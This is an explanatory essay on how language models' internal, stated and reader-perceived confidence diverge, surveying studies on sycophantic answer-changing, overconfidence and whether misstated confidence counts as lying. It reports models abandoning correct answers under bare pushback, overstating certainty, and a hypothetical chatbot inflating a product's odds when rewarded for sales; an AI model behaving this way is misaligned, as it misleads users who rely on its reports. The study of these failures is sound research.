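Seeing its own answer made Gemma more confident, even though this gave it no new information. Contrary advice lowered its confidence too much, by an average of 2.58 times the correct amount when its answer was hidden. Supporting advice had about the right effect, at 1.1 times the correct amount. This asymmetry is a reason to doubt that sycophancy alone explains the result, since a model that simply deferred to others should overreact to agreement too.

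In the earlier example, confidence should fall by about 17 points, from 80% to 63%. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to about 37%, and the model would switch to an answer that it should still consider less likely. An average ratio is a rough guide to any one case, partly because ratios become very large when the correct change is tiny. The points at which Gemma began to switch are easier to interpret:

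| Adviser's accuracy | Bayes' rule favours switching below | Gemma switched more than half the time below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma usually gave way to an adviser with 50% accuracy on two-option questions, which is no better than chance, unless its own confidence was above 0.77. These figures are for cases where Gemma's earlier answer was hidden from it. In an ordinary chat, that answer stays in the conversation, and the two biases partly cancel out.

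Two tests suggest that copying does not explain why a model tends to keep an answer it can see. In the first, the team asked Gemma which of two numbers was even and showed it a wrong answer presented as its own. Gemma changed that answer 74.5% of the time, so it was not copying blindly, but the task was so easy that copying could still matter on harder questions. The second, better test attributed the visible answer to another model. Gemma then changed its mind about equally often whether it saw the answer (33.2%) or not (31.3%).

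The study also tested Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o, o1-preview and a small DeepSeek model. GPT-4o and o1-preview were more likely to keep an answer when they could see it, and GPT-4o overreacted to contrary advice. The team could not check o1-preview for overreaction because its probabilities were unavailable. The DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all.

Because these swings are internal, a steady stated confidence can be unfaithful. If a model's internal confidence drops from 80% to 37% after a contradiction, a stated confidence that stays at 80% no longer matches it. To remain faithful, the stated confidence would also have to fall to about 37%, even though that drop is an overreaction.

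### The same question in other words

The simplest way to test whether stated confidence holds steady is to keep the answer fixed and change the request. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) did this in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, using DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. They showed each model its own answer and asked for the probability that it was true. They then asked again in different words, and finally asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 1.

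The scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8, so a program that accepted only answers above that level would have changed its decision on them when the wording changed. The study didn't repeat the same prompt as a control. Wording probably explains DeepSeek's changes, since it ran at a temperature of zero, but Sonnet ran at its default temperature, so some of its movement may be random.

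Other results also suggest that rewording a prompt has fairly small effects. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that a differently structured request moved four of five models by less than 0.10. On the same questions, stated confidence was 25 to 60 points higher than token probability, a gap much larger than the effect of rephrasing, and it remained too high under the new wording. In *I-CALM* (2026), the correlation between GPT-4o mini's stated confidence and its token probabilities stayed near 0.54 across reworded prompts, and its calibration hardly changed. But these figures describe whole sets of answers, and they can hold steady while individual scores change.

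Psychologists call the correlation between repeated measurements of the same thing reliability, and it limits how well a measure can correlate with anything else. If errors are random,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of *x* × reliability of *y*)

If stated confidence has a reliability of 0.64 and the internal measure is perfect, their correlation cannot exceed 0.80. We can use this limit to check whether noise alone could explain the weak link between stated and internal confidence. Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.135 on individual answers. If the true correlation were 1, the two reliabilities would have to multiply to about 0.018, so at least one of the measures would be almost pure noise. That seems unlikely given how little rewording moves the scores, although none of these studies reports a reliability coefficient. Scores that move little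 can still be unreliable, because if nearly all of them are between 0.90 and 1.00, a shift of 0.05 is enough to reorder them.

Steadiness is also easy to achieve for bad reasons, since a model that always says 95% is perfectly steady. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, therefore measure three properties:

- **Robustness** is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence across equivalent prompts that lead to the same answer. Scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 on one question would give 0.92.
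- **Stability** is the same calculation for differently worded answers with the same meaning.
- **Sensitivity** is how much more confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

Xia and colleagues show why a confidence measure also needs sensitivity, the ability to tell different answers apart. They simulated a method that bases its score on the difficulty of the question and ignores the answer. It has an AUROC of 0.83, a calibration error of 0.01 and perfect stability, but zero sensitivity, because it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score. They also tested ten methods of estimating confidence, including asking the model, on 11 models. Most were robust and stable but had trouble telling different answers apart. Stated confidence may therefore hold steady partly because it reflects the question rather than the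 answer.

Text around the question can affect stated confidence more than the wording of the request. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) asked a model for its confidence in partial reasoning traces, with and without additional context. On average, the model gave the same traces higher confidence when the context was included. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks all raised stated confidence.

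### Whose answer it is

Models' stated confidence shows a bias similar to the choice-supportive bias in Gemma's probabilities. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models a multiple-choice question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared in the model's part of the conversation in one version and in the user's part in the other.

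The models had more confidence in an answer when it appeared to be their own. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for a stated percentage and 26.8 for a verbal rating from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. Sycophancy would instead make the models more confident in the user's answer.

The models had not produced most of these answers. The researchers put each of the four options in turn into the model's part of the conversation, so the extra confidence comes from labeling the answer as the model's own and can't come from any trace of having worked it out. The requests also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, which may account for part of the effect. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, since only one is right. Depending on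 the method, it added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own, and to between 135% and 243% when they appeared to be the user's.

P(True) is computed from the model's probabilities, so this experiment gives some evidence on whether stated confidence and an internal measure move together. On average they moved in the same direction, but the relative size of the changes varied by model. Presenting the answer as the model's own raised Qwen3 30B's P(True) by 7 points and its stated percentage by 35. For Gemma 3 4B, P(True) rose by 31 points and the stated percentage by 12.

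Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking for its confidence, which lowered ECE by 10 to 26 points. But the test favours this method because three of the four options for each question are wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence will improve calibration. The differences also appeared on maths problems and open-ended questions, where they were mostly smaller.

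### "Are you sure?"

Research on bare challenges mostly records whether a model changes its answer, which is only indirect evidence about confidence. The best-known early test is the FlipFlop experiment, which Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) described in *Are You Sure?* Ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, and a simulated user then challenged every answer, right or wrong. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. The wording made a large difference:

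| Challenge | Answers changed | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 23.5% | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 27.3% | −8.1 |
| User claims a PhD in linguistics and disagrees | 47.0% | −17.9 |
| User reports that a teacher called the answer wrong | 54.4% | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 57.3% | −22.9 |

The models changed more answers when the user who disagreed had no stated qualifications than when the user had a PhD. If the changes had been based on evidence, disagreement from the user with a PhD should have changed at least as many answers.

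The question "Are you sure?" is evidence against an answer if users ask it more often after wrong answers than after right ones. Suppose they ask it twice as often after wrong answers. A model that was 80% sure, with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of its answer, should then lower those odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. To justify switching on a two-option question, users would have to ask it more than four times as often after wrong answers. In the experiment, the challenge carried no information, but the models had no way of knowing that.

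Every model changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. Changing an answer is therefore a weak sign of low confidence in it. GPT-4's accuracy still fell because 88% of its initial answers were right. The changes to right answers lowered accuracy by about 9 points, while the changes to wrong ones could have raised it by at most 4.

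More recent models seem to change their answers less often when simply asked "Are you sure?" *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this question changed 4% to 11% of answers, while an explicit false claim changed 15% to 34%. The tasks differ from those in FlipFlop, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

How often a model gives way also depends on the wording of the pressure script. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) compared a standard script with 12 alternatives on three small models. On average, the alternatives lowered this rate by 13, 22 and 29 percentage points. Each estimate rests on fewer than 40 questions, but the differences are large enough to make comparisons between studies unreliable unless the wording matches.

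Most challenges both tell the model it is wrong and name another answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) separates the two and finds that, for short factual questions, naming another answer had almost all of the effect. This seems to conflict with FlipFlop, where no challenge named an alternative, possibly because the FlipFlop tasks listed only a few options, often two, so rejecting one pointed to another. If naming a wrong answer has most of the effect, the model may be responding less to the user's displeasure than to a plausible answer it had passed over.

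### Confidence under sustained pressure

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tracked stated confidence through several rounds of persuasion. When a model changed its answer, its stated confidence had usually declined step by step beforehand, as a report of confidence should. Models that started with lower confidence were also easier to persuade. But asking models to state their confidence made them easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. Asking seems to have little effect without attempts at persuasion. Zhang and colleagues found that it left accuracy unchanged and did not significantly alter the answer probabilities of instruction-tuned models.

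Internal confidence also shifts under pressure. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) studied reasoning models whose user had suggested a wrong answer, and measured

log [P(correct answer) / P(user's answer)]

at the end of each sentence of the reasoning. A probe on the hidden states of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters explained 74% of the variation in this ratio. In the same model, hidden states revealed sycophancy better than the text alone did, by 15 percentage points. When this model gives in, then, it is not merely being polite while its probabilities stay put, and a reader may not see the change coming.

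Stated confidence and the internal probability of the right answer both fall under persuasion, but these findings come from two studies that used different models and different conversations. Neither study measured both on the same answers, so their results don't show whether the two fall together or by similar amounts.

Some evidence suggests that stated confidence reflects something that persists across prompts. In Kumaran's experiments on commitment, models rated their confidence in an answer before learning that they would have to decide, in a separate prompt, whether to submit or withhold it. In the four models that did not reason in text, the later decision accounted for 11% to 48% of the variation in ratings given as categories, after allowing for correctness. Correctness accounted for at most 5%.

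Confidence that lasts may be a trait of the model rather than a judgement about the answer. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained models on 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone who believed they were incapable. They trained other copies on reactions written as if by someone who believed they were capable. The table shows how the "incapable" copies differed from the "capable" ones, with a range where the team repeated the training.

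| Model | Stated confidence (1 to 9) | Answers changed after pushback (points) | Factual accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.3 | +11 to +47 | −0.5 to −1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | −1.5 | 0 | −4.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | −0.7 | 0 | −0.5 |

Training lowered stated confidence in all three models, although they retained nearly all their knowledge. Llama also became more likely to change its answers when challenged, while the other two were as likely to do so as before.

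## What readers take a model's confidence to be

Stated confidence can mislead a reader even when it matches the model's internal signal and stays the same under pressure. Perceived confidence is how likely a reader thinks the answer is to be right after reading the response. Information can be lost between internal and stated confidence, and again between stated and perceived confidence.

Suppose a chatbot has an internal confidence of 60% in an answer but says it is 80% sure, and the reader comes away 90% sure. The chatbot overstated its confidence by 20 percentage points, and the reader added another 10. A reader who distrusts chatbots might instead lower the 80% to 60%, which matches the internal confidence even though the chatbot misstated its confidence and the reader misread the statement. A study that compares only internal and perceived confidence can't show where a mismatch arose.

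A reader who knows the subject should use that knowledge too, so a gap at the second step is not always a fault. Most experiments therefore use questions that participants probably cannot answer themselves.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

The best-known measurements come from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). Its two main experiments involved 301 native English speakers in the United States. Each participant read a model's explanations of its answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The internal measure of confidence, which participants never saw, was the probability of the chosen letter for MMLU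 and P(True) for trivia.

The calibration gap is the readers' ECE minus the ECE of internal confidence. The discrimination gap is the AUROC of internal confidence minus the readers' AUROC. In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations:

| Model | ECE, internal | ECE, readers | AUROC, internal | AUROC, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
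| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

The readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities separated the two fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by trusting the models too much. GPT-4o's small calibration gap of 0.024 doesn't mean that readers shared its level of confidence, because its internal confidence tended to be too low, while at least half of the readers' error came from confidence that was too high.

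The choice of questions may exaggerate the overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the range of internal confidence fairly evenly, so they included many that the models found hard. GPT-4o got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample. Someone who expected it to be right 85% of the time would have been well calibrated on the larger sample but overconfident in the experiment. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which got about half right in both the selected questions and the full set.

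### Longer explanations and better-matched wording

The second experiment varied the confidence and length of the explanations. Each opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third kind gave only the answer and the expression of confidence, in about nine words.

Readers' confidence rose with the confidence of the wording, as it should. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although the extra text did not help them judge the answers. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest ones.

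These results help separate the two losses. Readers responded to doubt when the wording expressed it, so much of the gap in the first experiment probably arose because the models' ordinary explanations omitted the doubt. The effect of length belongs to the second step, since readers were more confident when more text followed the same expression of confidence.

Steyvers and colleagues then examined the effect of matching the wording to internal confidence. They used two cut-offs to assign "not sure" to low internal confidence, "somewhat sure" to medium and "sure" to high. They kept only the ratings in which a participant had happened to see the matching version. In these ratings, the readers' ECE was 0.150 for GPT-3.5, 0.225 for PaLM 2 and 0.111 for GPT-4o, and their AUROC was 0.694, 0.652 and 0.689, respectively. Both gaps were narrower than in the first experiment for all three models.

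This was a simulation, because no participant used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence. The team also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, GPT-3.5's readers had an ECE of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.649, so a little over half of the improvement did not depend on choosing the best cut-offs.

Wording that better matched the model's internal confidence did not help participants choose the right answers to the multiple-choice questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know enough to replace it, though outside an experiment they could have looked up the correct one.

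### Unhedged answers and first-person hedges

Two other studies from 2024 tested what people do with a model's answer. The models they used are now old, but their findings about readers may be less dated.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models expressed confidence or doubt. With an ordinary prompt, about 5% of answers expressed either. When prompted to express their confidence, the models expressed certainty more often than doubt, and only 53% of the answers they called certain were right.

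The team then showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, each with the opening words of a reply from a fictional AI called Marvin. Participants relied on Marvin about 90% of the time when it sounded certain, and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it hedged. They also relied on plain statements, such as "The answer is", nearly 90% of the time. So people rely on a model that leaves out its doubt about as much as they rely on one that claims to be sure. But a choice between relying and checking is a coarse measure. Readers may have thought the plain answers somewhat less likely to be right than the confident ones, but still likely enough to use.

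In three further groups of 25, participants saw whole answers and learned after each round whether their decision had been right. The group for whom Marvin's wording always matched its correctness made the right decision 97% of the time. A second group saw five confident mistakes in the first 20 rounds, and their accuracy was only 86% in the rounds where the wording was reliable. A third group saw five needless hedges instead, and their accuracy recovered to 98%. Overconfidence seems to do more lasting damage than needless hedging, though the groups were small and Zhou and colleagues had removed the worst-performing fifth of participants.

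Readers may also be partly responsible for the missing hedges. A reward model, which scores answers during preference tuning, gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the human ratings used to train it, hedges were more common in rejected texts (5.02%) than in preferred ones (4.47%). The difference is small, and some hedged texts may have been rejected because they were worse in other ways.

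*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how hedges affect readers in an experiment with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. A fictional AI search engine answered four of the questions correctly and hedged a randomly chosen half of its answers, so the experiment separates how readers respond to a hedge from whether the hedge is justified.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
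|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but...") | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...") | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The evidence that hedges reduce reliance is stronger than the evidence that the first person matters. The paper bases its conclusion that first-person hedges work better on the finding that only they differed significantly from no hedges. But the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other, and within each group, an impersonal hedge lowered agreement more (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than a first-person one did (from 79.5% to 73.4%).

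Kim and colleagues also asked people why the AI had expressed uncertainty. Most thought it had trouble answering the question. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem human. Readers who believe either explanation have little reason to trust the answer less.

### Newer studies find weaker effects

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a June 2025 experiment in which 5,151 American chatbot users each saw a single exchange about gardening, physics or medicine. Most versions carried a high or low confidence cue, such as "85%" or "30%", which the researchers assigned without reference to any model's confidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 with a high-confidence cue and 3.62 with a low one. The effect did not differ significantly between cues given as percentages, labels or wording.

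This effect is surprisingly small for such different cues, especially compared with the strong effects in the two experiments that varied wording. One likely reason is that participants in those experiments saw many answers and could compare "I am sure" with "I am not sure", while Warren and colleagues showed each person only one answer. Someone who sees "30%" once, under a fluent answer, may not know how to interpret it.

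Interviews with eight users support this explanation. Although percentages are more precise than hedges, the users did not agree on what a confidence percentage measured. Some took it to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the response that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check again. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

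Where an uncertainty cue is placed also affects how people respond to it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at detecting errors. A cue for the whole answer, unlike the token cues, lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

### Why one hedge means several probabilities

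In the survey by Terranova and colleagues, ten native speakers of each language gave a lowest and a highest confidence for each of 80 hedged answers written by GPT-5 mini. The last column shows how often the raters' ranges fell into two groups with a gap between them.

| Language | Average lowest | Average highest | Hedges that split the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.39 | 0.61 | 13.8% |
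| French | 0.37 | 0.63 | 5.0% |
| German | 0.37 | 0.61 | 3.8% |
| Italian | 0.47 | 0.69 | 13.8% |
| Chinese | 0.41 | 0.66 | 1.3% |
| Hindi | 0.39 | 0.68 | 12.5% |
| Japanese | 0.34 | 0.60 | 25.0% |

Even a single rater typically read a hedge as a range of confidence 0.2 to 0.3 wide, and raters also disagreed with each other about some hedges. For most of the English hedges they disagreed on, only one rater differed from the rest. At least two differed on three hedges: "I barely have any confidence in this", "I guess d" and "There's a chance this is correct".

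Each of these phrases has two reasonable readings. Having no confidence in an answer could mean that it is almost certainly wrong, or that it is no better than a random pick, which would be right 25% of the time on these four-option questions. "I guess" can introduce a blind guess or a modestly stated opinion. "There's a chance" is literally true of any probability above zero, but people often say it when the chance is small. Japanese raters disagreed about answers with two hedges, such as the Japanese for "I can't assert it, but it may be a". Some may have taken the second hedge as further doubt and others as ordinary politeness.

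Raters probably disagree more than the results show. Terranova and colleagues excluded six of the 70 raters for giving strong statements a minimum below 40% or weak ones a maximum above 60%. This removes careless raters, but it would also remove anyone who sincerely read the phrases differently. Italian raters also gave weak hedges higher values than English raters did, but this may be because GPT-5 mini's Italian hedges were stronger.

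*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that people interpret "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" similarly enough for use in standard scales in medicine and intelligence work. However, "possible" had a very wide range of meanings in the studies mentioned earlier. A standard scale can define its phrases for users, but a chatbot's readers normally have no definitions to look up.

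### All three quantities in one study

Terranova and colleagues used these ratings to estimate how people would read the hedges of other models. Their software finds the rated phrases most similar to a new phrase and averages their ratings, with a typical error of 0.075. They applied it to models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3.5, Aya Expanse, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and EuroLLM families.

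On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities of the option letters were the best calibrated, followed by sampling consistency, then hedges as people would read them, then stated percentages. The letter probabilities had an average expected calibration error of 0.11 with a plain prompt and 0.28 when the models also had to produce a hedge, so asking for a hedge may have disturbed these probabilities. The models were significantly better calibrated in English than in every other language except French. Differences in accuracy did not fully explain the gaps between languages.

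The order changed when five of the models answered without multiple-choice options. Hedges then had an ECE of 0.490, compared with 0.537 for the average token probability. Both were very poorly calibrated, and with AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.554, they distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

The study concludes that internal, stated and perceived confidence do not align. But its main figures compare each with correctness, so they don't show how far apart the three were on individual answers. The raters also judged how likely the AI seemed to think its answer was to be right, which is not quite perceived confidence, because a reader can think a chatbot sounds 90% sure and still give its answer a 60% chance of being right.

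### Has a misread statement done its job?

Readers can be misinformed even when a model's stated confidence matches its internal confidence. For example, a model with an internal confidence of 0.60 might output "60%" along with a long explanation that predictably leaves readers 75% sure.

One view is that the statement is adequate because it is accurate, anyone can check it against the internal measure, and it has the same value for every reader. If the model said "45%" so that these readers would infer 60%, it would mislead anyone who took the number literally, including software and people who saw the answer without the explanation. Readers can also learn how to use a model's wording, as Zhou and colleagues' participants did almost perfectly with Marvin's after about 20 rounds. Learning would be harder if the wording changed to suit each reader.

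The opposing view is that people ask how confident a model is in order to decide what to do, so a statement that predictably leads them to the wrong decision has failed. If a weather service knew that the public took "a chance of storms" to mean clear skies, it could not defend the phrase by citing its literal meaning. Zhou and colleagues lean toward this view. They propose measuring how people in a particular setting rely on a model's expressions of confidence, then adjusting the model accordingly, with stricter thresholds where mistakes do more harm.

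It is hard to maintain that a hedge matches a model's internal confidence if most readers misjudge it, because researchers score a hedge's decisiveness by the probability that readers would take from it. A number, by contrast, has a value that doesn't depend on its readers. Even if a model always used the same hedge for the same probability, this would help only readers who knew its scale.

When a model states its confidence as a number, developers can avoid much of the conflict by keeping the number and changing the text around it. They could shorten the explanation or state that "60%" means the chance that the answer is right. This works best when readers err in the same direction. If half of them take "I guess" to mean 20% and the other half take it to mean 50%, no adjustment to that hedge will suit both groups, and a clearly labeled number is better.

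## When a stated confidence is an honest self-report

If a chatbot says it is 95% sure of an answer in which its internal confidence is only 60%, it is tempting to call the chatbot dishonest. That charge rests on four premises:

1. The model has a degree of confidence in its answer.
2. An internal measure, such as token probability or sampling consistency, reads that confidence.
3. The model's statement expresses a different degree of confidence.
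4. A speaker whose statement departs from its own confidence is dishonest.

The conclusion follows if all four are true, but each is open to doubt.

### Does the model have a degree of confidence?

Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a claim a credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean this literally. Such attributions can't be shorthand for token probabilities, because they concern claims such as "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" rather than which token comes next. Researchers also say they want models to be honest about their internal states, which assumes that models have such states.

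"Confidence" has to be read literally here. If it meant only a measured quantity, the first premise would be trivially true, but the fourth would no longer apply. For example, a person who says they feel calm while their pulse is racing is not lying about their pulse.

Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have credences, but they find the evidence inconclusive. They set aside what models say about themselves, since a model trained to imitate people would talk about its confidence whether or not it had any. A better argument is that credences would explain some of models' abilities, such as navigating a simulated place and then describing it. But statistical patterns in language might explain these abilities too. Probes can predict from hidden states whether a statement is true, but they could also do so if the model had desires that correlated with the truth.

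One reply is to distinguish base models from chatbots. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) write in *Are language models rational?* that being false is a defect in a belief but not in something merely imagined. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, true or not, so they argue that a base model's internal states are generally not beliefs. Training that rewards truthful answers could turn them into beliefs. On this view, a chatbot could be capable of dishonesty even if its base model is not.

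Another reply tests whether attributing beliefs to models helps to predict what they do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. For each case, 16 prompts asked for probabilities, decisions or bets. The researchers then tried to explain all 16 responses with a single number *z*, the model's degree of belief about that case. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula was

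log-odds of choosing "yes" = α + β × log-odds of *z*

where α and β are fixed for each prompt. In the most capable models, a *z* estimated from some of the responses predicted the others well, ranking 80% to 95% of pairs correctly. Weaker models were much less predictable. A second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions.

These results strengthen the argument from explanation, because a single credence is a simple explanation for many different choices. They don't settle whether models have credences, since Keeling and Street use the word for a real state that causes behaviour, and Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs. The cases were also about outside events, not whether the model's own answer was right.

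Models' credences may also be irregular. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that irrelevant evidence lowers models' confidence, which it would not do to an ideal reasoner's. But people break the rules of probability too, and we still think they have beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder had two models write several passages of reasoning about the same case and state a probability after each. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which passage came before. Confidence therefore depends partly on the individual run, so a fair test of honesty would compare the stated probability with the confidence of the run that produced it.

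### Is a token probability a belief?

Some researchers treat token probability as belief by definition. *When to Trust Context* (2025), for example, measures how strongly a model "believes" its answer by the average log probability of the answer's tokens. Keeling and Street look for a rule that would justify this step and find a problem with each candidate. Suppose a model is asked whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and the probabilities of its first word are 0.50 for "Yes", 0.10 for "Sure", 0.20 for "No", 0.12 for "Probably" and 0.08 for unrelated words. (These figures are invented.)

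| Rule | Credence | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.50 | Ignores "Sure", which means the same |
| Total for all words of agreement | 0.60 | Treats unrelated words as if they were doubt |
| Agreement as a share of agreement and denial | 0.75 | Ignores "Probably", which also expresses a view |

It is unclear how to include "Probably", because 0.12 is the probability that the model writes the word, not the level of confidence the word conveys. Rewording the question can also change all three results.

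Hofweber and colleagues defend the third rule and deliberately exclude hedged replies. They treat "I am quite sure that Fincher directed it" as agreement plus a comment on the speaker's own state. The argument from mismatch depends on this separation, because hedges that helped define the credence could hardly be compared with it. But the rule assumes that the model's yes-or-no answers reveal what it believes, and Hofweber and colleagues accept that the rule would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

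A token probability is a model's disposition to write a word, which is not enough to make it a belief. Hidden states that merely carry information are not beliefs either, any more than animal tracks in snow are. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions that an internal representation must meet to count as belief-like. One sign of belief would be that the same state also guides other behaviour, such as abstaining or betting. Token probability helps predict when models abstain, but it explained only about a tenth of the variance in Gemma's confidence ratings, and it changes greatly with the text before the answer.

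Keeling and Street are more open to sampling consistency if the temperature is 1 and the software doesn't exclude unlikely tokens. But they see no explanation of why a credence should be reflected in the spread of answers. A person who is 60% sure that Jefferson was the third president will say "Jefferson" every time, because it is their best guess.

The internal measures also differ in which answers they rate as doubtful. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared three of them on science questions, taking the 10% of cases with the most uncertainty under each measure. Their figures imply that semantic entropy and P(True) shared only about 15% of these cases, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The closest pair shared about 37%. Gani and colleagues suggest that models may have no single uncertainty signal independent of how researchers estimate it.

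A stated probability may sometimes be a better measure of a model's belief than its token probability. In Smolin and Wilder's best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. If behaviour is the test of belief, a mismatch between stated and token probabilities could mean that the token probability is inaccurate. However, the analysis assumes that stated probabilities equal *z* on average, so a general overstatement would appear only as a shift in the point at which the model switches from "no" to "yes". Of the models they examined, the strongest had switching points closest to those in its instructions, which is some evidence against a large overstatement on these tasks.

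### Whose "probably" is it?

If a model writes "probably" when its internal confidence is 0.5, and readers take the word to mean 0.7, the model has overstated its confidence by the readers' convention but not by its own. Faithfulness scores usually follow the readers' convention.

Philosophers disagree about what gives a model's words their meaning. Steffen Koch argues that names in a model's text refer to what they normally refer to, because reference is inherited from earlier use. If the same is true of "probably", it keeps its ordinary meaning however the model tends to use it. Green's reply, *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025), focuses instead on what speakers mean by their words and do with them. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* denies that a model's words have meaning, though it accepts that people can learn from them. If that is right, the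 third premise fails, because the statement expresses no degree of confidence.

The ordinary convention is sensible for a public chatbot, since its readers have nothing else to go by. But even a number may not describe the speaker's own confidence. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being 99% sure that Paris is in France from believing that there is a 99% chance that it is. The two seem to differ when, for example, a test result that settles a question is in a sealed envelope. You might be 50% sure of the answer while knowing that the evidence in the envelope points strongly one way. Lennertz argues in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* that such cases do not refute the view that credences are thoughts about how probable the evidence makes something.

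Many of the experiments ask for "the probability that the answer is correct". A reply of "70%" could be a claim about the answer rather than a report of the model's own state. If so, the reply is good if answers given that probability are right 70% of the time, and a mismatch with internal confidence is not a misreport. "I am 70% sure" is more clearly a self-report.

### Lies, mistakes and habits

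The fourth premise is too simple even for people, who can misstate their confidence without lying. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) likewise separates lying from hallucination by whether the model intends to lie.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) applies this idea by comparing what a model says with what it appears to believe. The researchers ask a neutral question three times, then ask two questions about related details. If the answers are inconsistent, they don't count the model as having lied, because it has no settled belief to contradict. This rule is reasonable for lies about facts, but it excludes the cases where overstated confidence matters most, such as when a model gives a different answer each time and calls each one certain.

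Researchers could test whether a model lies about its confidence by varying its incentive to lie. Suppose a chatbot rates a supplement's chance of working at 60% when asked neutrally, but at 95% when its instructions reward sales. The change would be evidence that the chatbot raised its estimate to sell the supplement. Most of the mismatches researchers have measured between internal probabilities and stated confidence occurred without such an incentive, so they are poor evidence of lying.

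Some mismatches between stated confidence and token probability may be honest errors. The experiments on Gemma suggest that a model evaluates its answer separately from the token probabilities. If that evaluation gives 90% and the model reports 90%, the report is sincere even if the token probability is 60%.

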